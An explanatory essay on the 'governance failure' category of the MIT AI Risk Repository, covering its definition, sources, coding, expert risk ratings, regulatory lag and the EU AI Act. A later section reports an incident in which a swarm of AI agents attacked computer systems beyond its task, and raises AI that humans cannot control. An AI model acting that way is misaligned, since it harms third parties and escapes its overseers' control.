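# Governance failure as a risk category in the MIT AI Risk Repository

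## What the repository is and how it defines governance failure

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of the risks that researchers, companies and governments have associated with artificial intelligence. Its maintainer is the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works closely with the University of Queensland. The group copied each risk from published classifications of AI risk, the repository's source frameworks, and sorted the risks under common headings. Heading 6.5, governance failure, is roughly the risk that laws and regulators fall behind the technology, so that its dangers go unmanaged.

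The team built the database because people who write about AI risk do not share a vocabulary. One framework uses "privacy" for the risk that a model might leak its training data, while another uses it for freedom from government surveillance. Conversely, "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "Goodhart's law" all refer to much the same thing, an AI system pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal instead of the goal itself. This makes it hard for a regulator comparing two such documents to tell whether they agree.

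Policymakers use the repository to map risks, companies use it in internal risk assessments, and auditors and researchers build on its categories, so the wording of a category like 6.5 can be reused well outside the repository. Credo AI, an AI governance company, drew on the repository for a framework that connects more than 100 regulations to risk scenarios and controls.

### How the team built it

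In April 2024, the team registered its research plan and searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that proposed a classification of AI risks across several industries or places. Two reviewers screened the results with a machine-learning tool that used their decisions to rank the remaining records by likely relevance. One of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant records. When a paper they already knew to be important had still not appeared, they switched to a different model, which found it within the first two records. They also followed citations forwards and backwards and asked experts what they had missed. The database search supplied 21 of the 43 documents in the first release, and the citation searches and experts supplied the rest.

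Because the team wanted broad classifications, it excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk. A law review article entirely about why regulation lags behind technology would not qualify, however good it was. The repository's material on governance failure therefore comes from authors who were listing many risks at once, and only partly from people who study regulation professionally.

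Five members of the team then copied out the risks in their original wording, along with category names, descriptions and page numbers. They worked alone, with a single reviewer coding each risk, and brought difficult cases to regular meetings. The team acknowledges that having two people do this work would have reduced the chance of error, and that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The database also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so an entry shows only that someone thought the risk was worth listing.

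The first release, in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 documents. Up to March 2025, the team received 44 recommendations for further documents and accepted 22. Between March and December 2025, it received 78 more and accepted nine, bringing the total to 74 documents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks in these documents. An older total of more than 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks is still in circulation. It appears in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) and excludes the last nine documents.

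### Two ways of sorting a risk

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers try to file everything under an existing classification, revise it to account for what doesn't fit, and repeat until little is left over. The team did this twice because some source frameworks explained how risks arise while others listed the kinds of harm that result, and it could not merge the two.

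The Causal Taxonomy covers how risks arise. It began as a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and now classifies each risk by three factors: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed to end users. Each factor has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

The Domain Taxonomy classifies risks by type of hazard or harm. It has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. A chatbot that accidentally gives wrong medical advice would fall under misinformation in the Domain Taxonomy. In the Causal Taxonomy, it would count as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

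Governance failure belongs to the sixth domain, socioeconomic and environmental harm. The domain also covers power centralization (6.1), inequality and worse jobs (6.2), the devaluation of human effort (6.3), competitive dynamics (6.4) and environmental harm (6.6). Unlike emissions or lost work, which are harms in themselves, a missing law causes harm only when something else goes wrong. Governance failure and competitive dynamics are therefore better understood as conditions that make the repository's other risks more likely to go unchecked.

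### What the definition requires

The MIT AI Risk Repository defines governance failure as "inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms that fail to keep pace with AI development", which lead to "ineffective governance and the inability to manage AI risks appropriately".

The definition requires that either regulatory frameworks or oversight mechanisms be inadequate. Regulatory frameworks are the rules, and oversight mechanisms are the means of checking that people follow them, such as inspections, audits and staffed agencies. A country with a strict AI statute but no one to enforce it would seem to meet the definition, as would one whose capable agency has no statute to apply.

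The inadequacy must also be relative to the pace of AI development, so rules that were adequate for the systems of 2023 could become a governance failure by 2026 if they stayed the same while the systems changed.

Finally, the definition requires that governance be ineffective and that risks not be managed appropriately as a result. This is the weakest part of the definition. It is almost redundant to say that inadequate regulation leads to ineffective governance, and "appropriately" doesn't specify how much risk a well-governed society would tolerate. Two people could accept the definition but disagree about whether any governance failure exists, because one thinks current AI is mostly harmless and the other thinks it could kill millions.

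The team's longer description is broader than the short one. In it, governance failure covers risks and harms that arise when institutional, regulatory and policy mechanisms "fall short" of managing AI. It presents keeping pace as one of three challenges that make good governance of AI difficult, rather than as part of the definition.

**Liability.** It is hard to establish who is liable for the harm when an AI system fails. Legal principles developed around human actors, whose intentions and actions a court can usually identify and judge. A model's output comes from interactions among millions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and often nobody can reconstruct why the model produced it, which makes it difficult to assign fault. The team concludes that people harmed by the system may have no recourse, and that developers lose a legal reason to take safety engineering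 seriously.

Regulation can lag behind AI because a new rule has to go through drafting, debate, consultation with industry and the public, and implementation while AI systems keep changing. This delay is known in the literature as regulatory lag, or the pacing problem. The repository team worries that rules will arrive late, and also that they will be immature and leave out important matters. Its example is copyright law, which does not explicitly address many aspects of AI-generated content. The team adds that such lags could become more dangerous as systems gain more harmful capabilities.

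Regulators may be unable to get companies to act safely. The team says this is often because companies have the technical expertise and proprietary data, so they know far more than regulators do about what their systems can do and how people might use them. Without that knowledge, regulators struggle to write rules that address the actual problem.

Of the three problems, only slow rule-making depends on the pace of AI development. If AI progress stopped, courts would still face opaque decisions and companies would still know more than their regulators. Someone who reads only the short definition will think of governance failure as a problem of speed and will probably underrate these other two problems.

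The description of the influence challenge also has a gap. The word "frequently" implies that ignorance is only one reason a regulator might fail to influence a company. A regulator could fully understand a model and still lack the legal power to stop its release, or have the power and be unwilling to use it. The team does not develop these possibilities, although they call for different remedies, since better information does little for an agency that has no authority to act on it.

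The description may also be out of date. The team wrote it for the 2024 release, using source frameworks from 2016 to 2023. For example, the statement that no comprehensive framework "at present" assigns legal responsibility to AI agents is based on a 2016 literature review. It may still be true, but a reader in late 2026 should check it.

### Where the category came from

The Domain Taxonomy began as the *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, published in 2022. The repository's team chose it because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive classifications available. It had six areas and 20 more specific risks, none of which was governance. Its socioeconomic area covered environmental damage, inequality and job quality, the undermining of creative work, and unequal access to the technology. The omission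 of governance is understandable, since Weidinger and colleagues were classifying harms that language models might cause to people, whereas governance failures, such as slow legislation, are failures of institutions.

The gap appeared as soon as the team applied the scheme to a wider literature. One member coded a sample of 100 risks and discussed with a colleague the ones that didn't fit. Many of these concerned technical failures and security weaknesses in AI systems, and the team created new categories for them. Others broadly belonged in the socioeconomic area but matched none of its existing subcategories, so the team added two, "race dynamics and competitive pressure" and "governance failure". After a second sample of 100, the team renamed the race subcategory "competitive dynamics" and gave the two their present numbers, 6.4 and 6.5. The same team member then coded the remaining 577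 risks.

The full definitions came after this. Team members agreed on short ones, and a colleague wrote the longer descriptions using the risks already coded under each heading. The description of governance failure is therefore a summary of problems raised by a particular set of authors. Its three challenges do not follow neatly from the short definition because they were not derived from it, and they should not be read as a complete theory of how regulation fails.

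The name of subdomain 6.5 has stayed the same since 2024, and its short definition has barely changed. Over the same period, the Domain Taxonomy gained a twenty-fourth subdomain, on risks from interacting AI systems, and the number of risks in the database more than doubled. If the contents of 6.5 look different in 2026, the new documents are a more likely cause than a change in what governance failure means.

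### Where it stops and its neighbours begin

Three other subdomains are related to governance failure (6.5). Power centralization (6.1) concerns who gains the power and benefits that AI brings. The two overlap when a company becomes influential enough to weaken the rules that would bind it. That case falls under 6.1 if a paper emphasizes the company's dominance and under 6.5 if it emphasizes the weak rules.

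The border with lack of transparency (7.4) is less clear. That subdomain covers the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions, and the team's definition includes trouble enforcing standards and holding people accountable, which is nearly the same as the liability challenge. The longer description of 7.4 also mentions companies that keep their algorithms and data to themselves, which is close to the information asymmetry in 6.5. One workable test is to ask what would solve the problem. It belongs under 7.4 if researchers would have to learn to interpret the model, and under 6.5 if a law forcing the company to disclose what it already knows would be enough.

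Competitive dynamics (6.4) is the subdomain closest to governance failure (6.5), as its origin suggests. It covers developers or states that, under pressure from rivals, rush AI systems out to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. Governance failure covers the failings of those who should restrain these developers and states.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March. A proper test of whether the model could help criminals break into computer networks would take six weeks, and a rival plans to launch in April. No law where the company operates requires such a test. The company skips it and releases the model, which a criminal group then uses to attack a hospital.

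One author might describe this as "firms racing to market release models without adequate testing". That is 6.4. Another might write that "without mandatory testing, unsafe models reach the public", which is 6.5. Both are right about the same event, since the company had a motive to skip the test and nothing to stop it. A third author might put both points in one sentence, and then the reviewer has to choose. The team accepts that its domains overlap, but its rule is to code a risk as the author presented it and to give it the single most relevant subdomain. (The attack on the hospital, if an author listed it separately, would go under cyberattacks, in the domain of malicious use.)

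The choice of code also affects which remedy comes to mind. Under 6.4 the natural response is an agreement among competitors to slow down, and under 6.5 it is a testing law. A law that bound every competitor would also achieve much of what the agreement would, since no company would fall behind by waiting six weeks. But anyone who searches the repository only for governance failure will miss the entries that describe this same problem as a race, so a search for weak regulation should also include 6.4 and probably 7.4.

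## Source frameworks, coding and expert ratings

Governance failure accounts for 4% of the classified risks in the repository and appears in 20 of the 74 documents, or 27%. Competitive dynamics appears in 21% of the documents, power centralization in 41%, and unfair discrimination, the most common subdomain, in 63%. The 27% is probably an undercount, because some entries that attribute weak regulation to a race between companies may be classified under competitive dynamics instead.

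Slattery and colleagues give percentages for the subdomain instead of counts. Together, their percentages for cause, intent and timing fit a total of 58 entries and no other total near that size, so the 20 documents supply an average of about three entries each. With a total this small, a few decisions by one reviewer can change the results.

### The 20 source frameworks

The oldest of the 20 frameworks is a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues, and the newest are three from 2025, by IBM, Perlo and colleagues, and Uuk and colleagues. The insurer Allianz wrote one in 2018, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, wrote another in 2023. Wirtz and colleagues, who study public administration, wrote two (2020 and 2022). Three from 2023 cover very large risks or very advanced AI: Critch and Russell on harms to whole societies, Hendrycks and colleagues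 on catastrophes, and McLean and colleagues on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Each of the other nine has a different lead author: Clarke, Saghiri and Teixeira in 2022; Maas, Nah and Sherman in 2023; and Gabriel, Gipiškis and Hagendorff in 2024.

These 20 observations are not all independent. Meek, McLean and Hagendorff reviewed other people's work, so some of their entries may repeat claims from older papers. The count also includes Wirtz's team twice.

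The authors also mean different things by failed governance. The repository's written description of the subdomain cites eight of the 20, all in its passage on liability. It cites Allianz, EPIC, Saghiri and the 2022 Wirtz paper to support the point that it is hard to tell who is responsible when a system fails, and the 2020 Wirtz paper and Nah to support the point that complex or opaque decisions make this harder. It cites Meek for the worry about careless developers and Teixeira for the worry about victims without recourse.

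Only two of the eight sources, Nah and the 2022 Wirtz paper, support the passage on slow rule-making, even though the short definition of governance failure is mainly about failing to keep pace with AI development. Many more of the eight support what the description says about a problem that the short definition doesn't mention.

The third problem, that companies know more than regulators, has a single citation, to a general overview by Nah and colleagues of the uses and challenges of ChatGPT and similar tools. The overview is the second most cited document in the repository, with 933 citations by November 2025, but people cite overviews for many reasons, and few of them are likely to have checked its claim about regulators. The claim may well be right, but the repository isn't much evidence for it.

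The description draws on none of the six frameworks from 2024 and 2025. Governance failure also appears less often in documents added to the repository later. Going by the order of the team's table, it appears in 14 of the first 43 documents and six of the next 31. Some of the later documents have a narrow subject, such as risks from interacting AI systems, so the drop doesn't show that authors stopped worrying about regulation.

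Several public bodies have frameworks in the repository, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Britain's technology ministry and China's cybersecurity standards committee. None of these three has an entry under governance failure. Governments may be reluctant to list their own shortcomings as a hazard. Another possible explanation is that these bodies were writing technical guidance, where the quality of legislation is off topic.

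The team's exclusion rules probably matter more than either. One rule excluded documents about a single risk category, which shut out specialist work on regulatory lag. Another excluded documents limited to a single location. That makes sense for most risks, because a model that leaks private data can do so anywhere, but regulation is mostly national. The rule excludes a detailed study of why one country's agency failed to supervise AI companies, which would be some of the best evidence available. The team also excluded documents about the sources of risk in general, and weak regulation is arguably such a source. It added this rule and the single-category rule after registering its research plan, to keep only the most relevant documents.

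### Who causes governance failure, and when

The table compares the team's causal coding of governance failure with its coding of competitive dynamics, the closest neighbour, and of the whole database.

| | Governance failure (6.5) | Competitive dynamics (6.4) | All coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by humans | 55% | 65% | 38% |
| Caused by AI | 17% | 10% | 42% |
| Other or unclear cause | 28% | 25% | 20% |
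| Intentional | 3% | 40% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 53% | 45% | 35% |
| Other or unclear intent | 43% | 15% | 30% |
| Before deployment | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| After deployment | 28% | 25% | 62% |
| Both or unclear timing | 33% | 55% | 25% |

The repository attributes most governance failures to humans, which is unsurprising because humans write laws. The 17% it attributes to AI is less expected. The team codes a risk to AI when the author presents it as coming from the system's own decisions or actions. An entry about an AI decision that no court can trace might therefore be coded to AI, even though it is the court that fails to assign responsibility.

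Only two of the 58 entries (3%) present governance failure as intentional, which in the Causal Taxonomy means an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that lobbied against a testing law because the tests would delay its product would fit that description, as would a government that chose not to regulate to attract investment. Yet the source frameworks almost always describe governance failure as an accident or leave the intent unclear.

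Other researchers take deliberate governance failure more seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, or to offer self-regulation that may fail. They cite a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues on regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry. That paper's subject is probably too narrow for it to qualify for the repository. Deliberate failure needs a different remedy, because drafting rules faster does not help if a legislature has been persuaded not to write them.

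Governance failure is also the only one of the 24 subdomains whose most common timing is before deployment, which fits the idea that rules should apply before a product reaches the public. But only 40% of its entries are coded that way. The percentages correspond to 23 of the 58 entries before deployment, 16 after it and 19 that span both or don't specify. If a second reviewer moved three entries from the first group to the last, the last group would become the largest. A reviewer could reasonably do this, since a country without an AI law lacks one both before and after a model's release.

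Each risk had only one coder, so nobody knows how often a second would disagree. The team was more careful in choosing documents. Two people separately screened a trial set of 23 records and agreed on 21. They also both checked a tenth of the full texts and agreed on all of them. The broad findings, that humans cause most governance failures and that few are deliberate, would hold even if coders disagreed fairly often, but the finding on timing might not.

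### A risk, or a condition for other risks?

The team follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining an AI risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. It discarded 87 entries that did not fit the definition or were too broad to code.

One of these, from Hagendorff's review of the ethics of generative AI, read "Governance - Regulation". The team discarded it because it did not explain how regulation was a risk. Hagendorff's review still counts among the 20, so at least one other entry from it passed.

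Discarding the entry "regulation" was reasonable because the word alone names only a topic. If the entry had read "lack of regulation", it would probably have gone into subdomain 6.5, although a lack of regulation is not an occurrence either. It is a condition that might last for years without hurting anyone. Applied strictly, the definition of risk might exclude much of what the subdomain now contains.

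The main argument for calling governance failure a condition is that it avoids counting the same harm twice. If criminals use an untested model to shut down a power grid, the harm belongs under cyberattacks. Listing it under governance failure as well, because no law required a test, would record one blackout as two risks. This matters little in a catalogue but a lot in a risk assessment that adds up the probabilities.

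However, some governance failures cause harm of their own. Imagine that a hospital's AI system misreads a scan and a patient loses a kidney. The lost kidney comes under unreliable AI. If the patient then can't get compensation because no court can decide whether the hospital, the developer or the data supplier is at fault, they suffer a second loss, caused by the law. Listing governance failure also has a practical benefit, because the team recommends its 24 subdomains to companies as a checklist, and a company is more likely to think about missing rules if they are on it.

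Whether governance failure is a risk or a condition seems to depend on which of the repository's three problems is meant. Unclear liability can be a risk in its own right, because it leaves people without a remedy. Slow law-making and ignorant regulators are mostly conditions. Saeri and colleagues also describe governance failure and competitive dynamics as "conditions" under which the pressure to be careful weakens, but they asked experts to rate both as risks.

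### What the experts were asked

Five researchers who worked on the repository led the survey, so it is not an independent test of the categories. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. To qualify, experts needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

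Except when naming their top concerns, the experts rated only risks they said they knew about. Governance failure had 155 raters, more than any other risk except lack of transparency. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

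They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave governance failure about a 14% chance of leading to catastrophe. They gave competitive dynamics 16.6%, with a 95% interval from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the gap between the two is too small to mean much. Under pragmatic mitigations, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10%, while governance failure fell to between 5% and 10%.

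The 14% in the first result is closer to the chance of a catastrophe given that governance fails. It can't be the chance that governance will fail, because the scenario already assumes most of that failure. If AI keeps advancing and governments add nothing new, oversight is failing to keep pace more or less by definition.

Even on this reading, an expert could answer in two ways. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack without a testing law and a 6% chance with one. Asked about governance failure under business as usual, she could answer 10%, the chance of a catastrophe that governance failed to prevent, or 4%, the part of that chance due to the lack of a law. Both answers are sensible, and the average may well mix them. One participant raised the same problem about a different risk, asking whether the study wanted an absolute amount of harm or a comparison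 with some alternative.

The second scenario has the opposite problem, because it assumes that governments are making sensible efforts. That removes much of the governance failure, so the figure was almost bound to fall. The drop of four to nine points might still be useful as a rough estimate of how much danger ordinary government effort could remove. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario's description short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies, such as a licensing system or voluntary guidelines.

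The word "catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, at least one participant treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading the $100 billion threshold over five years. On that reading, a catastrophe could consist of steady losses that few people notice, which would be much more likely than a single disaster. Bad regulation is not among the ten kinds of harm in the scale, so anyone rating governance failure first had to imagine what harm it would allow.

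Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their panel. Their experts know about AI risk but have no track record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and restricting respondents to their own fields may have increased this effect. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The authors describe the percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

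As a check, they report that the panel's judgments broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, since true figures of 2% and 50% for governance failure would both meet it.

The experts assigned a lot of responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies, typically four or five out of five for most risks. One participant, writing about fraud, thought this was a category error, like holding judges responsible for the crimes that come before them, because a regulator's job is to make someone else deal with the risk. The objection has some force, but it is weaker for governance failure than for fraud, because in governance failure the regulator itself has performed badly.

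The project's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says the experts point to the need for enforceable rules. Many of them probably believe such rules are needed, and some said so in their comments. However, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have. The survey's ratings are a reason to take weak governance seriously, but they can't show that any particular law would fix it.

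## How law-making falls behind AI development

The repository's description cites few sources on slow law-making, but scholars of law and technology were studying it decades before ChatGPT. Two of their ideas, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem, explain most of the problem.

### Two explanations of the delay

People understand machines much better than they understand what machines will do to society. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that this leaves governments with a dilemma. They can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what to change. By the time its bad effects are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

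A technology gets harder to control partly because people adjust their lives to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups form with an interest in keeping the technology, and they obstruct change. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around an AI model will probably oppose a rule that takes the model away, even if it had doubts about buying the model.

The Collingridge dilemma holds only if a technology's effects stay unclear until change has become too expensive. There may be a period when the effects are fairly clear and change is still affordable, and a government that acts then escapes the dilemma. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* also denies that it is a true dilemma. Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies that stay easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting.

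The pacing problem is about institutions more than knowledge. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes's statement that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that many statutes are written as if the world will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. American agencies have to produce more and more analysis before a rule can survive in court. Legislatures tend to take up a subject after a crisis and may not return to it for decades.

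American food law is one of the standard examples. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. They soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Congress did not update the law until 1996.

Regulatory lag includes three delays. It takes time for people to notice a harm, for a legislature or agency to pass a rule, and for the rule to take effect, usually after companies and regulators have had time to prepare.

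### How long the EU AI Act is taking

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mostly according to how it is used. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties have been taking effect in stages since then, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

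The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing and border control, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for the listed uses, to December 2027, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, to August 2028.

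| | Listed uses, such as hiring | AI inside regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 39 months |
| Entry into force to application, as first planned | 24 months | 36 months |
| Entry into force to application, after the Omnibus | 40 months | 48 months |
| Proposal to application, after the Omnibus | 79 months | 87 months |

Slightly more than half of the wait now comes after the law was in force. The repository's account of slow rule-making mentions implementation but is mostly about drafting, debate and consultation, so its emphasis is probably on the wrong half, at least in this case. Nobody can say exactly when people in Europe noticed that a hiring program might discriminate, so the table leaves out this first delay, and the full lag is longer than 79 months.

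Some parts of the EU AI Act were not delayed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) records that enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, along with duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single capability index. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would rise by roughly 19 points during the 16-month postponement. The rise may be larger, because AI progress may have sped up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because models increasingly help to build their successors.

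The 19 points are evidence that legislators drafted their rules with different systems in mind, and that someone should check whether the rules still fit. They don't measure how much danger Europe allowed by waiting, because the index measures what the best models can do in tests, and many high-risk systems are far less capable. A crude program from 2021 can rank job applicants as unfairly as a model from 2027, so the case for regulating it barely depends on the score. A very capable model might also do little harm if its safeguards work.

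Counts of actual harm would be more useful if they were reliable. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. But, as Help Net Security notes in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, more cases enter the records as companies deploy more AI. The rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, or that more people used it and reported what went wrong. A separate count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026. That is more than the Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the two counts must measure very different things. Neither shows how many incidents an earlier law would have prevented.

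### A ban in eleven months

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI "nudification", turning an ordinary picture of someone into a fake sexual one. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to global outrage over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The outrage began at the start of January 2026. Negotiators agreed on the ban about four months later, on 7 May, but it took almost seven more months to come into effect, on 2 December.

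The EU's ban on AI nudification apps covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers also need adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they can put a system on the EU market, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

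This was quick because the harm was easy to see and hard to defend, and because a bill was already on its way. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus to 19 November 2025, before the outrage. Members of the European Parliament only had to add a clause to that proposal. A new law would almost certainly have taken longer.

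The eleven months also depend on where one starts counting. An app called DeepNude was already producing fake nudes of women in 2019. Measured from then, the ban took more than seven years, about as long as the high-risk duties will have taken from proposal to application. The shorter figure measures how fast the EU reacts to a scandal, but the harm had existed for much longer.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that AI was changing societies faster than institutions could adapt. He asked for common baselines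 for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate them. The EU took 39 months to pass its AI Act, even though it already had a parliament and the power to bind its members. Governments may be able to agree on a text within a year, but a working system of oversight seems much less likely.

### Is the lag really a problem?

All these figures measure the time from a new technology or proposal to a new rule. One can object that they ignore existing law. Someone who threatens to publish a fake nude of a woman unless she pays is committing blackmail, whatever software they used. In April 2023, four US federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said in a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems.

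Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar, has described four problems that technological change can cause for law. A technology may need restrictions that don't exist yet, or it may be unclear how existing rules apply to it. Existing rules may also cover too much or too little, or they may become obsolete. If a new AI product causes none of these problems, there is no legal gap to close, so it doesn't matter how long the legislature takes.

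This objection works well for hiring, where discrimination is illegal with or without AI, but less well for the most capable models, because ordinary law mostly deals with harm after it happens and rarely requires a company to test a model before release. This missing restriction is the first of the four problems, and courts can't do much about it before harm occurs.

Delay can also be useful, because early rules can make mistakes hard to reverse. If the EU had passed its 2021 draft within a year, the Act would have had no rules for the general-purpose model behind ChatGPT when it came out a few months later. The American ban on food additives usually serves as an example of law lagging behind science, but it can also be read as a strict early rule, based on a mistaken belief, that took 38 years to correct. Similarly, judges and juries in the early American lawsuits over silicone breast implants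 had to decide whether the implants were safe before researchers had enough data.

This argument is weaker where a legislature can easily revise its laws. The EU amended the AI Act before most of the duties for high-risk systems had started, which suggests that an early mistake need not last for decades. Legislators can also write in an expiry date or a regular review, so that a rule based on old information doesn't stay in force by default.

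The objection I find hardest for the lag thesis to answer is that some of the delay is deliberate.

The Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the Omnibus as part of an agenda to boost Europe's competitiveness. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in just over eight months, which shows that European institutions can legislate quickly, but it mostly gave companies more time.

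The postponement seems to reflect both a real inability to finish technical standards in time and a political choice to wait for them. The Commission first wanted the new start dates to depend on whether supporting material, such as these standards, was ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes how fixed dates replaced this "stop-the-clock" mechanism.

In the United States, it is easier to see that the delay is partly a choice. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects to Amodei's plan itself. Faster procedures won't help when officials have read a proposal and don't want it. The repository's coding rarely accounts for such choices, since it marks only two of 58 governance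 failures as intentional.

### Harms that cannot wait, and slowing AI instead

People who argue for waiting to regulate assume that a society can correct its mistakes later. This was roughly true of cars, because governments could still require cleaner engines after the smog appeared. But nobody can use the first disaster to learn what the rule should have been if the harm is permanent, as with an engineered disease that kills a million people or an AI system that humans can no longer control.

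Amodei's September essay gives a reason to think lawmakers have little time. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By comparison, the nudification ban took eleven months, which is quick for a law.

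This is one executive's worry, not a measured forecast, and even damage on that scale might be repairable. Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, some people will die because of the delay. The argument from irreversible harm therefore can't settle the matter without some estimate of how likely the disaster is.

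If law-making can't speed up, the other option is to slow the technology down. Marchant considered this in 2011 and thought a slowdown highly unlikely for any technology with real economic or military value. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

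In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace development more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could also block a model's training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

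Some critics think the plan goes too far or comes from the wrong person. Sacks calls it "regulatory capture" because small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large ones can. Karpf (2026), responding to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic is currently winning the race. These objections are reasons to be careful about who writes the rules, but they don't show that the present speed is safe.

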